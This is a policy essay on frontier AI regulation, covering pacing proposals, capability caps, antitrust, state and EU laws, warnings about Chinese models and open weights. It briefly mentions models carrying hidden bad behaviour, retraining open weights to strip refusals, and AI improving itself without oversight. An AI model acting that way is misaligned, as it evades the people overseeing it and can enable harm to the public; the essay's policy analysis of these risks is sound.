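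Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. It gives up some secrecy by doing so, and the evaluators may find things that embarrass it. Amodei wanted governments to make the other frontier companies do the same, but Lawfare noted that he has long said rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. A bipartisan draft law in Congress takes that approach, covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Startups would lose little from this part of the plan.

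Amodei wrote that the joint slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as reassurance, but a rival could take it to mean that the slowdown would protect the current leaders. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters. In Amodei's defense, the leader also has the most to lose from slowing down alone.

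Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reported that Altman also backed independent auditors and shared standards, while warning against concentrating AI in a few hands. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) described it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord placed very little burden on the signers and made it easier for Congress to do nothing, so it looks much more like the capture that Wei's experts feared than a licensing cartel.

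*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and pacing of the frontier in general. Amodei also addressed two points on which critics had attacked him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal law, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

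This partly answers Erick Erickson, who had complained that Amodei said nothing about liability. But Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, which is more lenient than strict liability, where a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Leaving states free to regulate also burdens Anthropic, since it may face fifty sets of rules, though complying with them would be harder for a startup that grew past the thresholds.

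Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic will lose sales as a result, and rivals that don't do the same can use the time to catch up. The safety benefit may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

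### OpenAI's limit on capability

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. The first version came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and was covered in Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). A week later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, made it company policy. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability and to have companies show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

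Their suggested yardstick is perplexity. Before developers turn a model into an assistant, they train it to predict the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how well it does. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right answer a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers more often plot pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

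A cap on AI's level of ability gives rivals more chance to catch up with the leader than a limit on the speed of progress does. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a scale of ability, a rival scores 80, and both gain 40 points a year. If they agree to go half as fast, the rival is still 20 points behind a year later. If they agree that nobody may pass 110 until certain safeguards are ready, the leader stops after three months and the rival draws level after nine. OpenAI's proposal would therefore protect the leader less than Amodei's. Accelerationists who fear a big gap in capability ought to prefer it, at least for competition among companies that can afford to reach the cap.

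Publishing the figures also had a drawback for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The limit itself might demand little of companies, because each would adopt it individually and the proposal names no one to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". If a government judged the safeguards, the limit would become a licensing requirement for the most powerful models, close to what Altman asked for in 2023.

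Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. A company could therefore stay under the cap and still build a much more capable model. He also thinks companies could game the measure, and that a cap would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

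Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest rival, which may give him a reason to criticize its measure, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found evidence for his main point. Among open reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (likely range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap, with a likely range of 16 months to nearly three years. Ivanov calls this slowdown the most a cap could achieve, and warns that the result may not carry over to closed models, especially if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

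### The antitrust exemption

The main legal obstacle to Amodei's second step is antitrust law. Before any of these proposals, Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust lawyers may deter even clearly beneficial collaboration, such as joint safety testing.

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a narrow bill on cooperation between AI companies. Its main target is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to copy some of its ability cheaply. According to the summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share mainly information about theft, distillation and weaponization of American models by adversaries. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts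 would stay illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting together, and would bear the burden of proving that they had followed the rules.

American laboratories with closed models would gain most from the bill. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues in their favor that Chinese laboratories are only months behind and that distillation helps them stay that close. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the bill, if it works as intended, would widen the capability gap that Verdon worries about. Several suppliers might also become suspicious of a legitimate startup at once. The sponsors' ban on boycotts should help, provided the startup can afford to sue.

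The bill would almost certainly not cover a joint slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration rejected the request, at least in public. The request is the strongest evidence in the record for the accelerationists' charge, because the incumbents did ask the state to let them limit competition. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, found that senators had put a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, so that effort at least was not a response to Amodei's essay.

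### Whether the fear is sincere

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) is the best-documented defence of the companies' motives. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the stories about hype and regulatory capture are "clearly false", and most of his evidence is about who holds fears about AI and when those fears started.

His broadest evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. People who worry about a subject may be more likely to answer surveys about it, and only about 15% of those invited responded to the previous year's round. Even so, the bias would have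 to be extreme to produce a majority among respondents if only a few companies held this fear.

Alexander also shows that Amodei feared AI long before he had an AI product to sell. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a 62-page debate about the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. At OpenAI in 2017, he hired an adviser who suggested that the laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. The adviser remembers Brockman repeatedly asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. So Amodei's plan for joint pacing is at least nine years old, and he had it before he ran a company that could profit from it. Altman called for governments to regulate superhuman AI on his blog in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed.

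Some employees have also risked or given up money over these fears. When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later backed down, but he couldn't have known it would. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". These cases are strong evidence that the employees who left were sincere, but weaker evidence about the executives who stayed, whose shares have become more valuable.

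Alexander has mostly won the argument he chose. The claim that AI companies invented the fear of extinction to sell chatbots doesn't explain why so many people with nothing to sell share that fear.

But a rule can entrench the company that asks for it even if the company's motives are sincere. Yandle's Baptists were sincere, and the bootleggers still profited. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how this can happen in AI without bad faith, because lawmakers rely on the dominant companies for expertise.

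A company's sincere concern about AI safety can give it a reason to want to keep its lead. Amodei believes that Anthropic makes its competitors safer by setting a good example, in what he calls a "race to the top", and he writes that this works better from the lead. Mowshowitz, who shares many of his fears, replies that Anthropic could do it from second place. If Amodei is sincere, he has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to prefer rules that preserve Anthropic's lead, and he may find it hard to tell them apart.

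Altman's fear of AI has been a poor predictor of the policies he supports. He was afraid in 2015, wanted licences in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, and called government approval disastrous in 2025, when rivals had caught up and the rules were no longer hypothetical. Companies may ask for strict rules when they are ahead, but two companies are too few to settle it. Anthropic's calls for a slowdown in 2026 fit that pattern, while its endorsement of SB 53 a year earlier fits less well.

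### The statement against Anthropic

The idea that the safety movement works for the incumbents is hard to reconcile with a statement the Center for AI Safety published on November 18, 2026, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's leaders had signed the center's 2023 statement on extinction. The center now objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that in February the company had dropped its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

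People can agree that a company isn't safe and disagree about everything else, so the statement isn't evidence that safety researchers and accelerationists want the same laws. But it does count against Erickson's description of the movement as funded by Anthropic's early investors and serving their financial interest in the company. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz funds, yet it attacked a company he had invested in when that company was soon due to sell shares to the public.

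## Whether AI safety laws burden small and open developers

Whether SB 53 hurts startups depends on which developers it covers, what they have to do, and what happens if they don't comply. Anthropic's endorsement of the law and OpenAI's request for a way around it don't settle the question. A company can even lobby for a rule to hurt its rivals and end up with one that exempts them.

The most relevant measures are California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed; New York's RAISE Act; and the part of the EU AI Act that covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT.

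### Whom the laws cover

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Never became law | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | About 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for strict ones |
| Money test | Compute costing over $100 million | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties | None |
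| Main duties | Safety plan, ability to shut down, yearly outside audit, reasonable care | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report on models and incidents | Much the same, plus a filing and a fee | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; above 10²⁵, also testing and risk reduction |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
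| Open weights | Some responsibility for copies | Same duties as closed models | Same duties as closed models | Less paperwork below 10²⁵ |

SB 53 has two levels of requirements, which its critics often treat as one. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish its release date, languages, intended uses and a few other basic facts, which most developers already include in the document they release with a model. Anyone above that threshold also has to report serious safety incidents within 15 days and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting their affiliates, have to write, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and only they face the law's civil fines.

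New York's law was tougher at first. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, it defined large developers as companies that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. An amendment she signed in March 2026 replaced that test with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The revenue test most helps well-funded startups with few sales. A startup with $1 billion from investors and hardly any customers could have fallen under the first version's main duties, but under the final version it is exempt from them until its revenue grows enough.

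One part of the New York law looks a little like a licence. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bars large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and filing it doesn't require officials to judge whether the model is safe.

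Small companies have most reason to worry about the European rules, because these have no revenue test. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free licence can skip much of the documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Open models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations lose this exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, people who adapt someone else's model generally become responsible as providers only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and then only for their own changes.

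### Who answers for a modified model

Open source developers objected to SB 1047 mainly because it might have made them responsible for what other people did with their models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune in August 2024 that no developer can predict every use of a model and that the bill would stifle open development.

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed was milder than that criticism suggests. It required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled. Anyone who retrained a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, became the developer of a new model and took on the duties for it. The original developer had to take reasonable care but didn't have to guarantee safety. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could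 easily find elsewhere.

But the bill did give developers some responsibility for copies of their models, both unmodified copies and those that somebody had combined with other software. Read literally, it covers a copy that someone retrained with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations only if the retraining cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the cheaper retraining at the center of the debate. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it wouldn't have helped Meta much, because developers still had to test how outsiders might make a model dangerous and couldn't release one that carried an unreasonable risk of enabling mass harm.

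Suppose a company spends $200 million on compute to train a model and publishes the weights. Criminals spend $50,000 retraining it to stop it refusing to help with hacking, then use it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage. That exceeds the $500 million threshold above which SB 1047 counted such an attack as a critical harm. California would have had to show that the company had been careless, perhaps because it never checked how easily the safeguards could be removed. The state could then have sought damages and a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation.

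SB 53 has no such duty of care. If the company had published an honest plan and followed it, the state couldn't fine it under that law for the attack. Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law, though they might well lose.

A company with a closed model can take reasonable care after release by watching for suspicious accounts and blocking them. A company that has published the weights can't do this, so the same standard is harder for it to meet, and its only sure precaution is not to publish. Safety advocates think the extra burden is right because nobody can take a release back. Howard would answer that the person who attacks the grid should be held responsible, and that holding the toolmaker responsible leaves the tools with a few companies.

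Neither side's argument has much to do with small developers directly, since almost none of them could spend $100 million on one training run. SB 1047 would have hurt them if it had deterred Meta from releasing the models they build on. That worry is serious, and it is the strongest form of the open source complaint. But Meta became more cautious about open release in 2025 even without SB 1047 in force.

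Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed. His main stated objection was that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, an argument that would have alarmed most startups.

### A fixed cost and an exemption

Suppose again that complying with a safety law costs a company $2 million a year, whatever its size. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

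| Yearly revenue | Burden with no exemption | Burden if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $100 million | 2% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the share of revenue spent on compliance is 2,000 times as high for the smallest company as for the largest. With one, it never exceeds 0.4%. If compliance cost $20 million, the maximum would be 4%, which is unpleasant but unlikely to decide which companies survive. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore answers most of the fixed-cost argument, at least as those laws stand today. Smaller frontier developers still have lighter duties under both laws, but tasks like filling in a web page cost less than $2 million.

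Neither law makes a developer wait for official approval. For a startup with a few months of money left, such a wait could easily cost more than the paperwork.

The example leaves out that more developers can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold as compute gets cheaper. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 chip about 28 million hours, so it costs about $56 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. (Real runs cost more, because chips rarely work at full speed.) If the price of compute halves every two years, the same run costs about $7 million six years later.

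What happens then depends on how legislators wrote the law:

- Under SB 1047, a model had to pass 10²⁶ operations and also cost over $100 million. Cheaper compute would have pushed models out of the law, so it could hardly have crept down to startups by accident.
- Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, more developers would cross the compute line, but they would have only the light duties until their revenue passed $500 million. That figure doesn't rise with inflation, as the dollar limits in SB 1047 did.
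- In Europe there is no second test. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $5.6 million on the same assumptions, so $2 million of compliance would add 36% to the bill even now.

In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would have passed the European threshold by the end of 2028. They also found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a fairly steady number of models each year. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, but the threshold does not adjust automatically. In California the Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

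Accelerationists also expect legislators to widen the rules later, and SB 53 gives them some support. The law's opening findings include a warning that smaller companies' models may one day pose a serious risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Brookings describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for future regulation. That approach is sensible, but it is roughly what accelerationists fear. In New York, some changes wouldn't need a vote by legislators. The RAISE Act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

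So far, governments have mostly moved toward lighter AI rules. SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047 did. New York narrowed its law before it took effect because, in Hochul's words, the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. But this evidence covers only two years, with no major AI disaster. Legislators usually tighten rules after an accident, and they may not protect small companies when they do.

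### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

SB 53 is less than a year old and the RAISE Act hasn't taken effect, so the best evidence on whether regulation shields large companies from competition comes from other laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to companies of almost every size and allows large fines.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law took effect. A week after enforcement began, the sites' use of these suppliers for visitors in the EU had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%.

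The usual measure of concentration adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Five suppliers with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 customers would score 2,850. If the two smallest each lost half their customers, total use would fall by 7.5% and the score would rise by 13%, to about 3,220. The score would rise even though the larger suppliers gained no customers, because each would have a larger share of a smaller market.

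Most of the extra concentration the study found came from suppliers that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained the most relative to others. People who worry about regulatory moats would predict this pattern. By the end of 2018, though, the changes had faded overall and lasted only in advertising, the part of the market that regulators watched most closely.

Small app makers may have done worse. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half.

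These results are a good reason to be suspicious of European-style rules that cover everyone. They are much less relevant to California's SB 53, because the GDPR had no $500 million revenue threshold to protect very small companies. Privacy law also governs the data these suppliers depend on, while SB 53's main duties concern catastrophic risks that ordinary app makers don't have to consider.

Published estimates of the AI Act's costs differ widely, and the best known are for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A 2021 study for the European Commission put the yearly compliance cost at about €29,000 for a system costing €170,000 to develop. A company with no quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, used such figures to estimate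 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The center said a business with €10 million in revenue could lose 40% of its profit by deploying one high-risk system.

Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that their figures were for companies starting from nothing, and that most AI systems wouldn't count as high-risk. They were right, so €31 billion is probably far too high. But a small company that starts from nothing and sells a high-risk system may face a bill like the one the think tank described. None of these estimates is much help in judging the burden on a company training a general-purpose model.

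### Sacks, Ball and the warnings about Chinese models

The privacy study also shows how a rule can hurt companies through their customers, since a website worried about its own legal position has a reason to stick with a well-known supplier. Official warnings about Chinese models, which David Sacks and Dean Ball argued over in July 2026, could have a similar effect.

The argument started with Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on July 16 and promised to release as open weights on July 27. It beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding and cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Axios that the danger lay in controls driven by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory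 capture".

Ball had moved from the White House to OpenAI, where he was head of strategic futures. He posted observations about the new model, which thezvi reproduced in *On Kimi K3*. Ball guessed that the Trump administration would eventually see that its best strategy was "to create large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models. It wouldn't need a ban, because every agency could "issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). He imagined a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible back doors in Chinese models and added, "It needn't be that well justified."

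Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, which would benefit Ball's new employer. Newcomer reported that Sacks denounced the "weaponization" of regulatory uncertainty. Ball answered that he wasn't calling "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" a good idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

Ball's phrases "I would guess" and "I'd assume they will do some version of this" support his narrow point that he was making a prediction. But he also called it the administration's best strategy and explained how to find a "happy middle ground", so it isn't surprising that people took it for advice. It didn't help that he worked for a company that would sell more if the prediction came true. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert says strong open models greatly reduce the profit margins that closed labs can expect.

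In the same list of observations, Ball said that open models as capable as Kimi K3 made the world only "a bit more dangerous", not enough for most people to notice, though he expected later models to be dangerous enough to matter. If he is right about the current models, a campaign of vague warnings to scare companies away from them would do little for safety and would mostly protect American suppliers.

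Ball had better evidence that warnings were already happening. He listed several government departments, as well as NASA and Congress, that had blocked their employees from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Ball the industry's "supreme village idiot" and said that Congress had restricted only some uses of DeepSeek's models, through a normal democratic vote. That distinction matters because anyone can read a statute and try to change it. But Axios had learned that officials had considered going further, with an advisory about Chinese laboratories and an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials had stopped those plans because they worried about stifling innovation.

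A vague warning can deter companies from using a model even if nobody enforces anything. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a bank would save $1 million a year by switching to a Chinese open model, and its lawyers see a 1% chance of trouble costing $30 million. The expected cost is $300,000, so the bank switches. If an official bulletin raises the lawyers' estimate to 5%, the expected cost becomes $1.5 million and the bank stays with its American supplier. This can happen without any official finding a back door, and Moonshot would have no ruling to appeal.

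This is why Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls such a policy protectionism without the usual burden of proof. A government that accuses a foreign company of selling below cost normally has to show that the price is too low and has harmed someone. The article adds that the accusation makes little sense for a free model, since it's hard to see how a lab that gives its weights away could later raise prices enough to recover its losses.

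Nearly 200 American startups complained that broad restrictions would raise their costs and strengthen the larger vendors, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. These startups have an interest in cheap models, but they are also the small companies that all sides claim to be protecting. OpenAI's official position was softer than its critics expected. A spokesperson told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national system to evaluate new models quickly. Amodei opposed a blanket ban and wanted controls based on what a model can do.

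Some warnings would be justified. A model can contain hidden bad behaviour, as Anthropic's 2024 experiment showed, and a bank should want to know if its model does. An agency that found such behaviour could publish its test so that Moonshot and everyone else could check the result, and it could run the same test on American models.

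## Whether releasing model weights spreads power

Open weights are meant to give customers an alternative, and a bank that avoids Kimi K3 because of a vague bulletin loses it. How much that alternative is worth depends on what companies control besides the weights. Providing an AI model involves making chips, filling a data centre with them, training the model, keeping or publishing its weights, and running it for customers, whose questions then become useful data. A company can gain control over the business at any of these stages, and publishing weights weakens that control at only some of them.

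| Layer | Who controls most of it | What publishing weights changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Almost nothing |
| Data centres | Five American companies | Little, though small models can run at home |
| Training | A few laboratories with billions to spend | Others can adapt a finished model but can't afford to make the next one |
| Weights | The developer | Ends the developer's control of that model for good |
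| Deployment | The developer, if the model is closed | Any company with enough chips can sell access |
| Users' data | Whoever runs the model | People who run their own copy keep their data |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Open models improved greatly over that period but didn't stop the hardware from concentrating. There is little reason to expect that they would, since anyone who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it.

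Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100 chips, and they rent nearly all of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The same clouds host open models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A bank that drops OpenAI for an open model may therefore still be paying Microsoft, but it is better off because it can move the same model to another host.

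Almost no one can afford to train a frontier model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as when GPT-4 came out. The final run is only a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs behind its released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Companies that can see what worked skip much of that spending, which probably helps explain how some with far less money make models nearly as good and give them away.

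Keeping up with the leading AI developers costs less than leading, but it is still expensive. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A university with a $10 million grant, 0.02% of OpenAI's budget, could retrain an open model to read X-rays but couldn't train that model's successor.

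Open developers also give up user feedback. When a hospital runs its own copy of a model, the patients' records stay in the building, and the developer never finds out which answers were bad. A closed company can learn from the answers users reject. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) names training directly on user feedback as one way closed laboratories might pull ahead.

### How far behind open models are

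The most recent measurement is by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of AI ability. On December 3, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

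These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. On the day of release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar averages from a different index, about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

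OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, yet open models stayed within a few months of the best closed ones. This is good evidence for the defenders of open weights, because the richest laboratories have not left everybody else behind, at least with the models they sell.

The gap is wider for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older open models on its own tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The tests differ, so the two results don't show whether the gap is now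 growing or shrinking.

Amazon's Ergo has the same score as Claude Fable 5, the model that Washington made Anthropic switch off in June. Amazon published Ergo's weights less than six months later, and no official can switch off the copies people have made. The score measures general ability, though, and officials were worried about Fable 5's potential for hacking.

### When three months matter

For most people a three-month gap hardly matters. A small company that uses AI to draft letters or fix its website would have been happy with the best model of September, and an open model can now do the same work. The software developer Stephen Bochinski ran Kimi K3 alongside Claude on ordinary coding jobs and couldn't tell them apart for practical purposes (*The Kimi K3 Moment*, 2026). That is only one person's experience, but the prices are public. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus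 5.5 for the same amount of text (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer's graphics chip match the best models from a year earlier or less. So a company that tried to dictate prices, or what its assistant may say about politics, would have to offer something customers couldn't get from a model they can run at home. That limit on companies' control is most of what LeCun wanted from open models, and they seem to be providing it.

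The same three-month lead could matter a great deal if AI starts to do much of the work of improving AI. Suppose a laboratory's private model lets its researchers work at four times their old speed, while an open model lets outsiders work at twice theirs. After a year the laboratory has done four years of work at the old pace and the outsiders have done two, so the lead has grown from a few months to about two years' work.

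Copying has so far narrowed the lead of the top AI developers. Followers learn by reading what the leaders publish, using the models they sell, and sometimes training on those models' outputs. But they can learn much less from a model that is used only inside the company that built it.

Compute would also matter more, because AI models running on chips would then do the work that scientists do now. Running a model the size of R1 takes at least nine H100s. If Anthropic could use half of its capacity for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, it could run very roughly 66,000 copies at once. A university with 900 chips could run 100. Even with the same weights, Anthropic would have roughly 660 times as many AI researchers.

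Anthropic warned in June that AI systems could design, train and improve their own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In the filing for its share sale, the company treats this self-improvement as a business plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Amodei wants a speed limit on AI's self-improvement, which suggests he doesn't think it would be safe for just any company to have a head start. Releasing model weights would do little to enforce such a limit.

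### Who publishes the best open models

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, listed the key open models of each year in a guest lecture at Harvard, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). All four models for 2023 came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Chinese companies made two of the four for 2024, five of the six for 2025, and all four for 2026. He spoke in October, before Amazon published Ergo.

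Accelerationists who rely on open models to keep American companies in check are therefore relying on a handful of Chinese firms, which give weights away for their own reasons. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other organizations run the model on their own machines, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The United States has received about 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. American limits on chip exports may therefore be one reason the developers of the best open models publish their weights.

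That reason could disappear if Moonshot had plenty of chips, because it could then earn more by keeping its customers to itself. It already sells access to models before releasing their weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was a paid service for 12 days before its weights came out. Companies can also change course quickly, as Meta did in 2025 when it became more careful about releasing weights.

The Chinese government could also require companies to get a licence before exporting model weights, perhaps once the models became good enough at hacking for the army to want to keep them to itself. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. American officials can discourage people from using Chinese models without banning them.

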